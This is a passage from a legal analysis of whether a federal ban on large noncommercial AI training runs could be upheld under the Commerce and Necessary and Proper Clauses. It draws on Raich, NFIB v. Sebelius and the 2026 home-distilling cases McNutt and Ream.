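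Under Stevens's approach this argument would probably fail, because Congress may choose among reasonable means. The argument would matter if a court adopted the "only practicable way" reading of *Raich* from the joint dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *NFIB v. Sebelius*. The dissenters compared home-grown marijuana to trophies from endangered species. Nobody can tell whether a hunter obtained a trophy before or after the law protected the animal, so Congress could ban the sale of all of them. A training run that needs its own power supply is much easier to identify.

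The government would have two good replies. Chip licences would not cover machines a university already owns, so inspectors would have to monitor the university's own premises, which also regulates local, noncommercial activity. Licensing with monitoring might therefore need the Necessary and Proper Clause as much as the ban does, even if it were less severe. A flat ban is also easier to enforce, because prosecutors would not have to prove that a trainer meant to sell or release the model, just as the agents at Monson's house did not have to prove where her marijuana was going.

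Large runs also don't have to happen at one site. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023. The next year the company Prime Intellect coordinated machines on three continents to train a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens, using about 6 × 10^22 operations. That run was far below the thresholds in either bill, so it doesn't show that anyone could train a frontier model this way. If distributed training became practical at larger scales, it would weaken the argument from visible sites, but it would also make the clause less important, because a run spread across several states continually sends data between them, and Congress can regulate interstate communications directly.

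Chip and data-centre controls look less adequate at a threshold of 10^24. The 960 chips for such a run need only a little over a megawatt, and a campus computing centre might already have them for climate models or drug research. Regulators could see the machines without knowing what they were computing. The government could then argue more convincingly that it has to regulate the training itself.

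Even so, Congress could regulate training without banning it. Under the joint dissent's reading, the university would ask why Congress could not give it a licence that required secure storage and regular inspection. The government would need evidence that such conditions fail. The LLaMA leak is some evidence, because the weights leaked even though Meta had limited access to approved researchers, but Meta had not kept them at one inspected site. The government might do better by showing that inspectors could not verify compliance at hundreds of laboratories, if a low threshold would cover that many.

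### Legislative findings

Congress could gather this evidence in hearings and write its conclusions into the statute. The Controlled Substances Act opens with six findings, and Stevens relied on them to answer the complaint that the government had no figures like those in *Wickard*. The table adapts the four findings that bear most directly on local activity.

| Finding in the drug law | Possible finding about AI | Support for it |
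|---|---|---|
| Much of the drug trade crosses state or national borders | Developers sell advanced models to customers in every state | Strong |
| Local distribution and possession swell interstate traffic | Weights trained privately reach the interstate market | Some examples, but no figures on how often |
| Nobody can distinguish local drugs from interstate ones | A file of weights does not show where or why somebody trained it | Good for the file, weaker for the training run |
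| Controlling the interstate trade requires federal control of local activity | Licensing would fail if Congress exempted noncommercial trainers | Depends on the threshold and on the alternatives |

Stevens wrote that the Court had never required such detailed findings for ordinary commerce legislation. He called them helpful when the connection to commerce "is not self-evident", as with a university model that nobody outside the university can use. He also rejected the demand for a separate finding on every drug on the list, so Congress would probably not need one for each kind of model.

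A finding that an AI catastrophe would devastate the economy, however plausible, has the same weakness as the findings in *Morrison*. Congress had found that violence against women discouraged them from travelling and from working in interstate business, and that it raised medical costs. The Court found this link insufficient because similar reasoning would let Congress regulate almost any crime whose effects add up across the country. The government would do better with a finding that names a rule for the AI market and explains how exempt training would defeat that rule.

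Even that kind of finding might not persuade every judge. Congress found in the Affordable Care Act that the insurance requirement was essential to the Act's other insurance reforms. The joint dissenters in *NFIB* mentioned this finding but still voted to strike down the requirement. They objected partly because Congress was compelling people to enter a market, which a training ban would not do. But they also listed other ways to reach the same goals, and judges could respond the same way to a finding that simply declared a training ban essential.

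The government could quote the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon with key foreign policy and national security implications". The phrase covers training whether or not anyone sells the model. But it appears in a recommendation that Congress stop states from regulating AI development, and the White House offered no evidence for it there. In the same document, the White House would leave the siting of AI infrastructure to state zoning law and opposes creating a new federal body to regulate AI. A court would probably treat the phrase as the executive's opinion, which carries less weight than a finding by Congress.

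*Constitutional Collision* (2026), an article from the law firm MBHB, connects this claim to *Raich*. Using an AI model can involve sending data to and from servers, which consumes bandwidth and electricity, and both have interstate markets. The article concludes that courts may be reluctant to let states regulate AI development and use outside the exceptions the White House proposed. If this argument justified federal power over all training, it would also justify federal power over nearly everything people do at home, because nearly all of it uses electricity. The Court could have upheld the gun law in *Lopez* on similar grounds, since the gun had presumably been bought and sold at some point.

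MBHB makes a better point about the line between developing a model and using it. Companies update their weights with information from customers' conversations, so training can be part of a service they already sell. This would help the government against a company that claimed its training was separate from its sales, but not against a university whose model has no customers.

In the university's case, the most useful findings would be specific to the threshold. Congress could estimate how many noncommercial trainers exceed it, how often weights have escaped from comparable institutions, and how many commercial runs would move to nonprofits if nonprofits were exempt. It could also explain why licensing chips would not be enough. If the statute let an official lower the threshold later, findings about runs of 10^26 operations would be weak evidence about runs of 10^24. Congress could therefore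 require the official to publish new evidence before each change.

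## Could a training ban be necessary but not "proper"?

Evidence about leaks, copying and chips could show that a training ban is necessary to a wider regulation, but the Necessary and Proper Clause also requires a law to be "proper". In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a law could be necessary without being proper. The law in that case required people to buy health insurance, whereas a training ban would not make anyone buy anything. Whether that difference would save the ban depends on what "proper" means, which judges and scholars dispute.

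### The insurance mandate

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 let insurers vary their prices only with age, tobacco use, location and whether the policy covered a family. It also barred insurers from turning ill people away, so healthy people had a reason to wait until they were ill to buy insurance. If many of them did, premiums would rise, more healthy people would drop out, and insurers might leave the market. Congress therefore required most Americans to have health insurance or pay a penalty with their income tax.

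Twenty-six states, several individuals and the National Federation of Independent Business challenged this requirement, known as the individual mandate. Nobody disputed that Congress could regulate insurers. The government argued that the mandate was an "integral part" of that regulation, so courts did not need to consider whether going uninsured affected commerce. A defender of a training ban would make much the same argument for applying the ban to a university that sells nothing.

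The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the mandate five to four, but only as a tax on people without insurance. Before reaching the tax argument, Roberts explained why neither the Commerce Clause nor the Necessary and Proper Clause could support an order to buy insurance.

### Roberts's reasons

Roberts accepted that courts defer heavily to Congress on whether a law is necessary, and he was willing to assume that the mandate was necessary. But he wrote that a law, however useful, is not a proper means if it undermines the structure of government that the Constitution established.

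He first compared the mandate with laws the Court had upheld under the clause. In each case, he wrote, Congress had used authority that was "derivative of, and in service to, a granted power". The prisoners in *Comstock* were already in federal custody. The bribery law in *Sabri* applied to organisations that received federal money. The law in *Jinks v. Richland County* (2003) paused state filing deadlines for certain claims while those claims were before a federal court.

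Roberts thought the mandate was different because the commerce power applies to people who are already doing something. Congress had ordered people to become buyers so that it could regulate them as buyers. He objected that this let Congress "create the necessary predicate to the exercise of an enumerated power". If Congress could do that, it could bring anyone under federal regulation by first ordering them to act. He considered such a power neither narrow nor incidental.

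Scholars disagree about what Roberts meant by "necessary predicate". The law professor Andrew Koppelman took it to mean that Congress cannot use the clause to solve problems that its own laws have created, and objected that this would contradict earlier cases. That reading would weaken the argument that a training ban is needed because licensing commercial labs would push large training runs to unlicensed nonprofits, since the licensing law would have created that problem. McConville, in *The (Not So Dire) Future of the Necessary and Proper Power*, thinks Roberts meant only that Congress needs an activity to regulate under the commerce power, and that the mandate had created one. Her reading fits the opinion better, because Roberts contrasted the uninsured with people who come under federal regulation through "some preexisting activity".

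In *NFIB*, the government relied mainly on *Raich* to defend the individual mandate. Roberts distinguished *Raich* because marijuana is fungible and because, as Stevens had stressed, Raich and Monson wanted only exemptions from a scheme they accepted as valid. The challengers in *NFIB* attacked the mandate itself. A university that wanted to use this distinction would have to attack the whole training ban rather than seek an exemption from it.

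### The joint dissent and Ginsburg's reply

Justices Scalia, Kennedy, Thomas and Alito agreed with Roberts that the clause could not support the mandate, but they wrote a joint dissent instead of joining his opinion. They argued that regulating an activity means directing how people do it and does not include creating it. The Constitution gives Congress one power to make rules for the armed forces and separate powers to raise an army and maintain a navy. They reasoned that Congress would not have needed the separate powers if regulating included creating.

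The four dissenters accepted that *Raich* had let Congress ban growing and possessing marijuana. They wrote that those bans did not take federal power into "a broad new field", because Congress already prohibited possession of many things. They thought that ordering people to buy a product did take it into a new field, and one without limits. At oral argument, the justices had asked the government what private conduct its theory would leave beyond Congress's control, other than conduct that the Bill of Rights or another express limit protects, and the government could not name any.

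Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by Justices Breyer, Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan, would have upheld the mandate under the commerce power, with or without the clause. She pointed out that Roberts had cited only two cases in which a federal law wrongly crossed the boundary between state and federal authority. They were *Printz*, on background checks for gun buyers, and *New York v. United States* (1992), on radioactive waste. In both, Congress had given orders to state governments, whereas the mandate applied directly to individuals.

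Ginsburg also could not see why requiring insurance was a greater power than others the Court had found implied, such as the powers to punish crimes, imprison people and charter a national bank. She asked how a judge should tell an "independent" power from a "derivative" one, or a "substantive" power from an "incidental" one. She wrote that Roberts's guidance to lower courts amounted to "You will know it when you see it."

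The joint dissenters replied that the theory behind the mandate mattered, not how burdensome the mandate was. A power to make people buy insurance might seem smaller than a power to imprison them, but under the government's theory, everything fell under federal control "simply because it exists". This reply answers Ginsburg's comparison with prisons and banks better than her complaint about vagueness, because judges would still have to decide when a theory of federal power had become too broad.

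### Is this part of *NFIB* binding?

Five justices rejected the government's argument under the clause, but no opinion on the point had five votes. No other justice joined that part of Roberts's opinion. The four who agreed with him about the clause voted to strike down the mandate, and the four who joined him in upholding the mandate disagreed with him about the clause.

Under *Marks v. United States* (1977), when no opinion has a majority, lower courts usually follow the narrowest reasoning among the justices who supported the result. The rule works badly here because the other justices who supported the result did not share Roberts's view of the commerce power. In 2012, a federal court in Vermont nonetheless treated his opinion as the narrowest and thought it might limit *Raich*. The same year, a federal court in Texas refused to combine his opinion with the joint dissent to make a majority.

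Roberts argued that he had to decide the commerce question because the mandate read most naturally as an order to buy insurance, and he would have had no reason to treat it as a tax if that order had been valid. Ginsburg answered that the rest of his analysis made no difference to the outcome, since he was willing to call the mandate a tax. The law professor Randy Barnett counts Roberts's discussion of the Necessary and Proper Clause as a holding, while Jerry Mashaw calls it "pure dictum", meaning commentary that does not bind later courts. In *Roberts at 10*, Gorod suggests that Roberts arguably didn't need to write it and may have wanted to console disappointed conservatives.

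A sentence in the part of the opinion about taxes, which Ginsburg and her three colleagues joined, complicates her position. Roberts wrote there that the Court "today holds" that people who abstain from an activity are safe from regulation under the Commerce Clause. That makes it easier to treat the rule about inactivity as binding. But the sentence does not mention the Necessary and Proper Clause, so it gives less support to Roberts's account of what is "proper".

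The Court has not clearly settled the matter since. McConville notes that seven justices upheld the registration duty in *Kebodeaux* a year later without citing *NFIB*. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Court avoided a question about the clause by reading the statute narrowly. For a training ban, the dispute would matter most in the lower courts, because the Supreme Court could adopt Roberts's reasoning even if it had never been binding, or limit it to orders to buy things.

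### A ban that compels nothing

On the narrowest reading, "proper" prevents Congress from forcing people into commerce. A training ban passes this test because people can obey it by doing nothing. A university that runs thousands of chips for a month is also clearly engaged in activity. Roberts listed growing wheat in *Wickard* and growing marijuana in *Raich* as examples of economic activity that existed before Congress regulated it, although the growers in both cases kept what they grew.

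He also objected, more broadly, that the mandate would let Congress "draw within its regulatory scope those who otherwise would be outside of it". A ban on noncommercial training would do the same if the training is not economic activity. Taken literally, that objection would defeat the larger-scheme argument completely.

McConville doubts that Roberts meant it literally. If the clause reached no further than the power it served, Congress would never need it. The result in *Comstock* would also be hard to explain, since no enumerated power covers imprisoning people or running prisons. Koppelman had similarly complained that the reasoning in lower-court rulings against the mandate "reads the Necessary and Proper Clause out of the Constitution completely". Roberts also accepted that Congress had acted within its authority in *Raich*, even though the drug law covered some purely local activity.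 It would be strange for him to approve that case after rejecting its reasoning a few lines earlier.

McConville still expects *NFIB* to have some effect. She argues that Roberts's real target was the commerce power, and that courts will look harder at laws that rely on both that power and the clause, especially if Congress uses unusual means or regulates local noneconomic activity. A ban on university training would arguably do both. LaCroix, in *The Shadow Powers of Article I*, instead describes a shift from disputes about the commerce power to disputes about the Necessary and Proper Clause. On either account, a judge today might examine the ban more sceptically than Stevens examined the drug law.

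A law is not proper just because it prohibits something instead of requiring it. In April 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down the federal ban on home distilling in an opinion by Judge Edith Jones, although the ban does not force anyone to buy or make anything. The ruling may be of limited use against a training ban because, as Somin (2026) notes in *Fifth Circuit Strikes Down Federal Law Banning Home Alcohol Distilleries*, the court considered only the taxing power and the Necessary and Proper Clause, not the commerce power.

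### Great powers

In *NFIB*, and later in *Kebodeaux*, Roberts relied on Marshall's rule in *McCulloch* that Congress cannot hold a great power by implication. Marshall's examples were making war, levying taxes and regulating commerce. *Rethinking the Federal Eminent Domain Power* (Baude 2013) traces the idea to the 1791 debate over the first national bank. Madison argued that anyone deciding whether the Constitution implied a power should consider its importance as well as its usefulness, because the drafters would probably have mentioned an important power. Hamilton accepted the principle but denied that the power to create a corporation was that important.

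The idea helps explain why the Constitution lists a power to tax. A government needs money for nearly everything it does, so if usefulness were enough, Congress could have taxed people even if the text never mentioned taxes.

Baude's main example is eminent domain, the power to take private land for public use. He argues that before the Civil War people thought this power too great to imply, so the federal government relied on the states to take land for it within their borders. The Supreme Court did not recognise a federal power until 1875. Burset, in *The Messy History of the Federal Eminent Domain Power*, disputes that early officials and judges uniformly denied the power, and shows that their views changed with politics. The disagreement suggests that it can be hard to prove from history that a power is great, even one as old as eminent domain.

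Baude thinks Roberts was right to ask about great powers but probably gave the wrong answer. In its early years, Congress used its census and militia powers to impose some duties on individuals, and Baude found no long practice of treating such duties as unconstitutional. He also shares Ginsburg's concern about vagueness. He writes that members of Congress may consider whether a power is great when voting on a bill, but judges need more precise reasoning to strike down a law.

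Much depends on how a court describes the power behind a training ban. If it is a power to forbid making a dangerous product, Congress has already used it in the federal laws on marijuana, machine guns and biological weapons, and Roberts wrote that *Raich* did not involve a great power. A power to decide which technologies may exist, or what research people may do on their own machines, sounds much more like something the drafters would have listed. The Constitution mentions science only to let Congress promote it through patents and copyrights.

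Prohibition gives challengers some historical evidence. Opponents of liquor secured the Eighteenth Amendment to end its production nationwide, banning manufacture as well as sale. This suggests that many people in 1919 doubted that Congress could permanently ban local production without a new power. The government could reply that the Court then read the commerce power narrowly, as in *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918), and that Congress needed no amendment to ban growing marijuana in 1970. That reply is good under current law but less convincing to a judge who cares mainly about how earlier generations understood the Constitution.

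The ban's scope would also matter. Marijuana is one product, whereas companies in almost every industry use AI, so a ban on all AI training would give Congress a say in how most of the economy develops. Statute B, the hypothetical law that bans training above a threshold and licenses smaller models, leaves most AI lawful, so it would be easier to defend as a means of regulating a market than a law that tried to end the technology.

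Baude also suggests that regulating the press might be a great power, which would explain Hamilton's claim that the Constitution did not need to protect press freedom. A university would probably gain little by comparing private research with publishing, because Baude accepts that Congress could still restrict the press under its listed powers, as copyright law does, and because the university could rely on the First Amendment more directly.

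### State sovereignty and limited government

On another reading, from *Printz*, "proper" protects state sovereignty. The Court extended this reasoning in *Alden v. Maine* (1999), holding that Congress generally could not use its listed powers to make states answer private lawsuits in their own courts. A training ban would mostly satisfy this reading, because it would apply to the people who train models.

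Some of those people, however, work for state universities, and a state might object that the ban interferes with how it runs its own institutions. The Court rejected a similar objection in *Reno v. Condon* (2000) and upheld federal limits on the sale of drivers' personal information by state licensing departments. It explained in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) that the rule against giving orders to states does not apply when Congress regulates an activity that both states and private people engage in. Congress could therefore apply the ban to the University of Texas on the same terms as to a private university, though *Alden* would limit private suits against it.

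Lawson and Granger read "proper" much more strictly in *The "Proper" Scope of Federal Power* (1993). They argued that a law is not proper if it regulates subjects outside the enumerated powers, even if doing so would make an enumerated power more effective. As McConville notes, they thought the wheat law in *Wickard* plainly failed this test. A ban on university training would also fail, unless the training itself counted as commerce. But a court could hardly adopt this reading without overruling *Raich*, which both Roberts and the joint dissenters treated as good law.

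The law professor Ilya Somin defends the result in *NFIB* on narrower grounds in *The Individual Mandate and the Proper Meaning of "Proper"* (2012). He argues that the mandate was improper because accepting the arguments for it would have given Congress virtually unlimited power to impose other mandates and made large parts of Article I redundant. He also discusses a broader reading, under which a power to impose mandates on the whole population is a major power of its own and cannot be incidental to another power.

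Koppelman rejects this approach. He points out that the Court was protecting state governments in *Printz* and *Alden*, and that the insurance mandate did not order state governments to do anything. He also warns that the kind of limits the mandate's opponents proposed would "randomly blow up large parts of the U.S. Code". Somin answers that nothing in *Printz* limits the word "proper" to threats against state sovereignty. *Lopez* and *Morrison* give Somin some support, since the Court struck down laws that gave no orders to states, though it decided both cases mainly under the Commerce Clause.

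If a court followed Somin's narrower reading, the government would need a better account of the limits on Congress's power than it gave at oral argument in *NFIB*. It could say that Congress may ban local production only if the product could enter or replace something in a regulated market, and only if exempting it would defeat a specific rule. Congress would still have a great deal of power, but not over private conversations or hobbies that produce nothing for such a market. If the government argued instead that Congress may ban whatever could cause a national catastrophe, that power would have no comparable limit. The joint dissenters in *NFIB* wrote that Article I contains no "whatever-it-takes-to-solve-a-national-problem power".

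### Reporting chips, admitting inspectors and destroying models

To enforce a ban, officials would need to know who owned large numbers of chips and what they were computing. They would also have to deal with forbidden models that already existed. Rules for these purposes require people to act, so *NFIB* is more relevant to those rules than to the ban itself.

Federal law already requires people to act in some situations. Ginsburg listed duties to report for jury service, register for the draft and file a tax return, as well as a 1792 law that made militia members buy firearms and a Depression-era order to exchange gold currency for paper money. Roberts replied that each of these carried out a power other than the commerce power. They would therefore give the government little support if it defended the training ban only as a regulation of commerce.

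A duty to report chips is easiest to defend if it applies when someone buys, sells or uses them, because it would then resemble the duty to keep wage records that the Court upheld in *Darby*. But if a foundation bought a thousand chips before the law took effect and has left them switched off, the foundation could argue that it is doing nothing and that, as Roberts wrote, Congress may regulate classes of activities but not classes of individuals.

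The foundation's argument would be plausible but not easy to win. The Eleventh Circuit rejected a similar argument when it upheld the Corporate Transparency Act as a regulation of owning and maintaining companies. Also, few people leave such expensive equipment idle for long. Congress could avoid most of the problem by forbidding anyone to operate or transfer more than a set number of chips without registering them. The foundation could then obey by leaving its chips off, just as a university could obey the ban by not training.

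Inspections would raise fewer questions about the clause. A university that trains models has chosen to do something the law regulates, and inspections help officials enforce that law. The larger obstacle is probably the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal safety inspectors generally needed a warrant to enter a business without consent, with exceptions for closely regulated industries. Under *Printz*, Congress could not order state police to do the inspections, though it could pay states that agreed to help.

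An inspection law might require owners to buy monitoring equipment or hire an outside auditor. This would be an ordinary cost of a regulated activity for a university running a large cluster. But for the foundation with its chips switched off, the requirement would be much closer to the insurance mandate, because the law would be ordering an inactive party to buy something.

The duty to destroy models is the most severe. The Sanders and Casar bill would apply it to any artificial superintelligence, and a broader law might cover models that people had trained lawfully before it took effect. Such a law would require a university to erase a model it had spent millions of dollars to make, even if the university was no longer training anything.

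Even so, the government could distinguish the duty to destroy a model from the insurance mandate fairly well. The mandate created new buyers, while destroying a model removes something that could otherwise enter the market. Finished weights are also easier to leak than a training run that has not started, so the duty may be more closely connected to regulating a market than the ban is. Congress could write the rule as a ban on possessing the model without a licence, the same form as the marijuana law in *Raich*. The university could then comply by deleting the file or handing it over.

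Older restrictions have often been gentler on existing owners. The machine-gun ban in *Stewart* spared guns already lawfully owned. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Court upheld a ban on selling eagle feathers obtained before the law protected the birds, but the owners could keep them. But a 2018 rule required owners of bump stocks, devices that let a rifle fire rapidly, to destroy or surrender them. The Court rejected that rule in 2024 because the devices did not fit the statute's definition of a machine gun, so it did not decide whether Congress could order their destruction. A university might also demand compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use.

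A court that found one of these duties improper would have to decide whether the rest of the law could survive. In *NFIB*, the four joint dissenters would have struck down the whole Affordable Care Act. The majority removed only an unlawful threat to cut off states' existing Medicaid funding, relying on a clause in the Medicaid law that keeps the other provisions in force if one is held invalid. Congress could include a similar clause in an AI statute, so that the training ban would remain if a court struck down the destruction duty.

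## What could the Supreme Court's home-distilling case change?

The Supreme Court may soon say more about what "necessary" and "proper" require. On 19 October 2026 it agreed to review the Fifth Circuit's ruling against the federal ban on home distilling. It will decide whether the ban is a necessary and proper means of collecting the tax on spirits. The commerce power is not at issue, but the Necessary and Proper Clause supports laws under every enumerated power, so the ruling could change how courts judge a ban on AI training.

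### The tax and the ban

Federal law taxes spirits at $13.50 per proof gallon (a gallon that is half alcohol), and the tax applies as soon as the spirits exist. Distillers must register their stills, get a permit and give revenue officers keys to the premises, which the officers may enter by day or night. Distillers may not operate in a house, or in any shed, yard or enclosure connected with one. The same provision bans distilling on boats, in breweries and on most premises where another business operates. Violators face up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $10,000.

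Congress first taxed spirits in 1791. Resistance led to the Whiskey Rebellion three years later, and evasion continued long after the government put down the rebellion. Congress banned stills in houses in 1866 and repeated the ban in a much larger reform of the tax in 1868. Between the two laws, a House committee estimated that at least seven-eighths of the spirits made in the country had escaped tax. The Department of Justice also cites the Treasury Secretary's report for 1866, which described great numbers of small stills hidden in attics and cellars in the largest cities.

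John Ream, who owns a brewery in Ohio and wants to make whiskey at home, has brought his own challenge to the ban. In *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, his lawyers, Alt, Grossman and Shapiro, read the committee's report differently. The tax was then two dollars a gallon, more than the spirits sold for, and the lawyers say the report was about large commercial distillers who found it cheaper to bribe officials than to pay. Two tax inspectors told the committee they had never found an illegal still in a house, although the government cites another witness who described one in a cellar. A congressman from Massachusetts had proposed the home ban without explaining it, and there is no record of debate.

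The timing also weakens the seven-eighths figure as evidence for the home ban, because the committee was describing evasion in 1867, when Congress had already banned stills in houses. Its estimate shows that the government faced enormous fraud, but not that home stills caused much of it. A judge who wanted evidence specific to home stills would probably also want evidence specific to noncommercial training runs, and a finding that advanced AI is a large interstate business would not provide it.

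### Two rulings in eleven days

Scott McNutt distils alcohol for fuel, with a permit, in a shed 261 feet from his house, and would like to make spirits to drink. In 2014 the federal Alcohol and Tobacco Tax and Trade Bureau sent him a letter saying he might have bought a still and warning him about the penalties for illegal distilling. He sued in Texas with three other hobbyists and the Hobby Distillers Association, which has about 1,300 members. Ream, a former aerospace engineer, had chosen his recipes and a $600 copper still but had not bought the still.

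The Fifth Circuit ruled for McNutt on 10 April 2026. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio and three other states, ruled against Ream on 21 April. Both courts accepted that the power to tax does not support the ban by itself, because that power only lets Congress make people pay money. They disagreed about what the Necessary and Proper Clause adds to that power.

| Issue | Fifth Circuit in *McNutt* | Sixth Circuit in *Ream* |
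|---|---|---|
| Effect on revenue | The ban stops people from making taxable spirits, so it lowers revenue | People buy taxed spirits instead of making untaxed ones, so it raises revenue |
| Milder rules | Congress can license home distillers, tax them and punish evasion | Stills are easy to hide in homes, and homes are hard to search |
| History | Past evasion does not show that the ban helps to collect the tax | Congress acted on long experience and a month of testimony |
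| Limits on Congress | The government's argument would also allow bans on home businesses and remote work | The ruling depends on facts peculiar to alcohol |

Whether the home-distilling ban raises revenue depends on what people would do without it. The ban costs the government money if most home distillers would otherwise register and pay the tax, but it probably brings money in if most would hide their stills and drink their own whiskey instead of buying it. Neither court cited figures on this. The Sixth Circuit let Congress make the prediction, while the Fifth Circuit looked at the direct effect of forbidding a taxable activity. A defender of a training ban would want the Sixth Circuit's approach, because the government would also be predicting what exempt universities and nonprofits would do.

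The Department of Justice objects that the Fifth Circuit's reasoning would rule out any condition on a taxed activity. Even a duty to register stills reduces the tax base a little, since some people would quit distilling rather than register. The department describes the home ban as a rule about location that moves distilling to places officers can inspect. That description fits a commercial distiller, who can rent suitable premises, better than a hobbyist with a five-gallon still. It would not fit a comprehensive training ban at all, because a university would have no lawful place to train a model above the threshold.

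Ream's lawyers argued that if the home ban is valid, Congress could put a nominal tax on bread and then forbid home baking. Judge Raymond Kethledge, who wrote the Sixth Circuit's opinion, answered that bread has no comparable history of tax evasion. He called alcohol "sui generis", meaning in a class of its own, "or very close to it". His reasoning therefore doesn't support a ban on home baking, but it also makes his opinion hard to use for anything except alcohol.

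### *Dewitt* and *Felsenheld*

Much of the dispute is about two old tax cases. In *United States v. Dewitt* (1869), the Supreme Court considered a federal ban on selling lamp oil mixed with naphtha, a highly flammable liquid. The government argued that the ban supported the tax on other lamp oils, because customers who could not buy the mixture would buy taxed oil instead. The Court found this connection "too remote and too uncertain" and held that the ban was a police regulation, which only the states could make.

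The Fifth Circuit thought the home-distilling ban resembled the ban in *Dewitt*, because Congress collects no tax on spirits that nobody is allowed to make. The government replies that the *Dewitt* Court distinguished the liquor laws because they applied to "the very articles which are the subject of taxation". This is a good reply, since the home ban was already in force when the Court wrote those words, although the Court referred only to distilling rules in general. But the Sixth Circuit's argument that drinkers will switch to taxed spirits resembles the one the Court rejected in *Dewitt*. The main difference is that home-made whiskey would itself be taxable, whereas the naphtha mixture was not.

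A challenger to a training ban could cite *Dewitt* because it struck down a federal safety rule about a dangerous product. The government also defended that rule under the commerce power and lost, because the rule covered sales within a single state. That part of the decision has little force now because, after *Darby* and *Wickard*, Congress could defend the same rule as a regulation of the market in lamp oil. *Dewitt* would be a more serious obstacle if Congress taxed licensed models and then defended a training ban as a way to increase their sales.

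In *Felsenheld v. United States* (1902), a manufacturer had put prize coupons in its tobacco packages. Federal law prohibited the packages from containing anything except the taxed article, and the government seized more than 1,400 of them. The Supreme Court upheld the law, holding that Congress may make any rule about manufacturing and handling taxed goods that is "not in itself unreasonable", and that this rule did not need an exception for things too small or light to affect the tax.

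The Sixth Circuit applied this test directly, since a ban on home stills is a rule about how people manufacture a taxed product. The Fifth Circuit read *Felsenheld* more narrowly, as a case about rules that help officials identify and measure what they tax. It saw no such purpose in a rule that prevents the product from existing.

*Felsenheld* would help a training ban mainly by analogy. The Court accepted a simple rule even though it covered some harmless cases. A compute threshold would also cover some harmless runs, such as a university's weather model, and the government could argue that judging each run separately would make the threshold much harder to enforce. But the tobacco manufacturer was already selling a taxed product to the public, so the case doesn't show that Congress can apply its rules to people who sell nothing.

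### The commerce argument that the government dropped

The government originally defended the home-distilling ban under the commerce power as well. Judge Mark Pittman of the federal district court in Fort Worth rejected that defence in July 2024, and his opinion shows how a sceptical judge might treat a ban on AI training.

Pittman assumed that home distilling, added up across the country, affects interstate commerce. He then asked whether the home ban served a comprehensive regulation of the liquor market. The Federal Alcohol Administration Act requires permits for alcohol businesses, regulates bulk sales and bottling, forbids unfair competition and prescribes warning labels. He did not think this was comprehensive enough, because Congress neither set how much liquor distillers could make, as it had with wheat, nor tried to eliminate the market, as it had with marijuana. Even if the Act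 had been comprehensive, he wrote, the home ban was not necessary to it, because nothing in the ban's text connected home distilling to interstate commerce.

Several AI proposals would have trouble meeting this standard. Under Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, officials would approve models before release but would not decide how many models companies could produce. Pittman might therefore consider the Act too light a regulation to support a ban on private training. Statute B, the hypothetical law that combines a training ban with market controls, would do better because it would close the market in models above the threshold.

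Parts of Pittman's reasoning are weak. In *Raich*, neither Stevens nor Scalia said that Congress must control the quantity of a product before it can regulate local production. The federal ban on growing marijuana doesn't require prosecutors to prove a link to interstate commerce. If every federal rule on local activity needed such a link in its text, the larger-scheme argument would have almost no purpose. Scalia would have asked whether exempting home distillers could undercut the permit system, and Pittman did not examine that.

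He did mention that Congress could have solved the problem by drafting the law to ban home stills whose parts had crossed state lines, much as some federal gun laws do for guns. An AI statute could require prosecutors to prove that the chips used in a training run had crossed a state or national border, which they could do in nearly every case. A stricter court might still object that most things people own have crossed such a border.

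No appeals court has reviewed this part of his opinion. The government did not defend its commerce argument before the Fifth Circuit, which treated the argument as forfeited. It did make the argument to the Sixth Circuit, but Kethledge upheld the home ban as a tax measure and did not rule on that argument.

### The request to overrule *Raich*

Ream lost in the Sixth Circuit, so in July 2026 he asked the Supreme Court to hear his case. He also asked it to overrule *Raich*, or at least to hold that Congress cannot regulate local, noncommercial conduct under the commerce power and that courts must examine such laws seriously. Alt and colleagues attack Stevens's dictionary definition of economic activity in *Raich* and his rational-basis review, and argue that the Court has quietly retreated from both since 2005. They add that the Court could reject Stevens's reasoning without deciding whether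 the drug law is valid.

The newest case Ream's lawyers cite is *Landor v. Louisiana Department of Corrections*, which the Court decided in June 2026. The issue was whether Congress could use its spending power to authorise lawsuits against state employees for burdening religious practice. The lawyers read the decision to mean that a law must serve the enumerated power itself, not just the policy of another statute. If they are right, the government would have to show that a training ban helps to regulate commerce, as Roberts and Thomas would already require. Showing that the ban advances an AI statute's safety goals would not be enough. *Landor* was about federal money, though, so courts may not apply it to market regulation in the same way.

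The government asked the Court to take *McNutt* instead and hold Ream's petition until it decided that case. Sauer, Shumate and colleagues wrote in *Brief for the Federal Respondents* that the government was "no longer advancing" the commerce argument and that no appeals court had ruled on it. In *Reply Brief for Petitioner*, Alt, Grossman and Shapiro accused the government of trying to keep the justices from reviewing *Raich*. They pointed out that the government had not admitted the commerce argument was wrong and could return to it later.

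The justices did what the government wanted, at least on *McNutt*. They considered both petitions at their conference on 16 October and granted only the government's. The Supreme Court's docket for Ream's case, *John Ream, Petitioner v. Department of the Treasury, et al* (2026), showed no decision on his petition by late November, so the Court is probably holding it. Eleven groups of outsiders had filed briefs by then, including Ohio and 14 other states, and Randy Barnett, the law professor who argued Angel Raich's case before the Court in 2004.

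The Supreme Court's docket for *McNutt*, *Department of Justice, et al., Petitioner v. Scott McNutt, et al* (2026), lists a deadline of 13 January 2027 for McNutt and the other challengers to file their main brief. In late November it listed neither the government's main brief nor a date for oral argument. If the Court hears argument by the spring, it will probably decide the case by early July 2027. Andrew Grossman, one of Ream's lawyers, also represents McNutt. He can't count on the Court to reconsider *Raich* in a case about taxes, but he can still attack the deferential standard that the government uses in both cases.

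### If the Court rules only on taxes

The government could win on narrow grounds if the Court follows Kethledge and relies on the long history of liquor tax evasion, but that ruling would do little to support a training ban. The Department of Justice itself argues that upholding the home-distilling ban would not justify laws without a similar history, and a university challenging a training ban would surely quote that argument.

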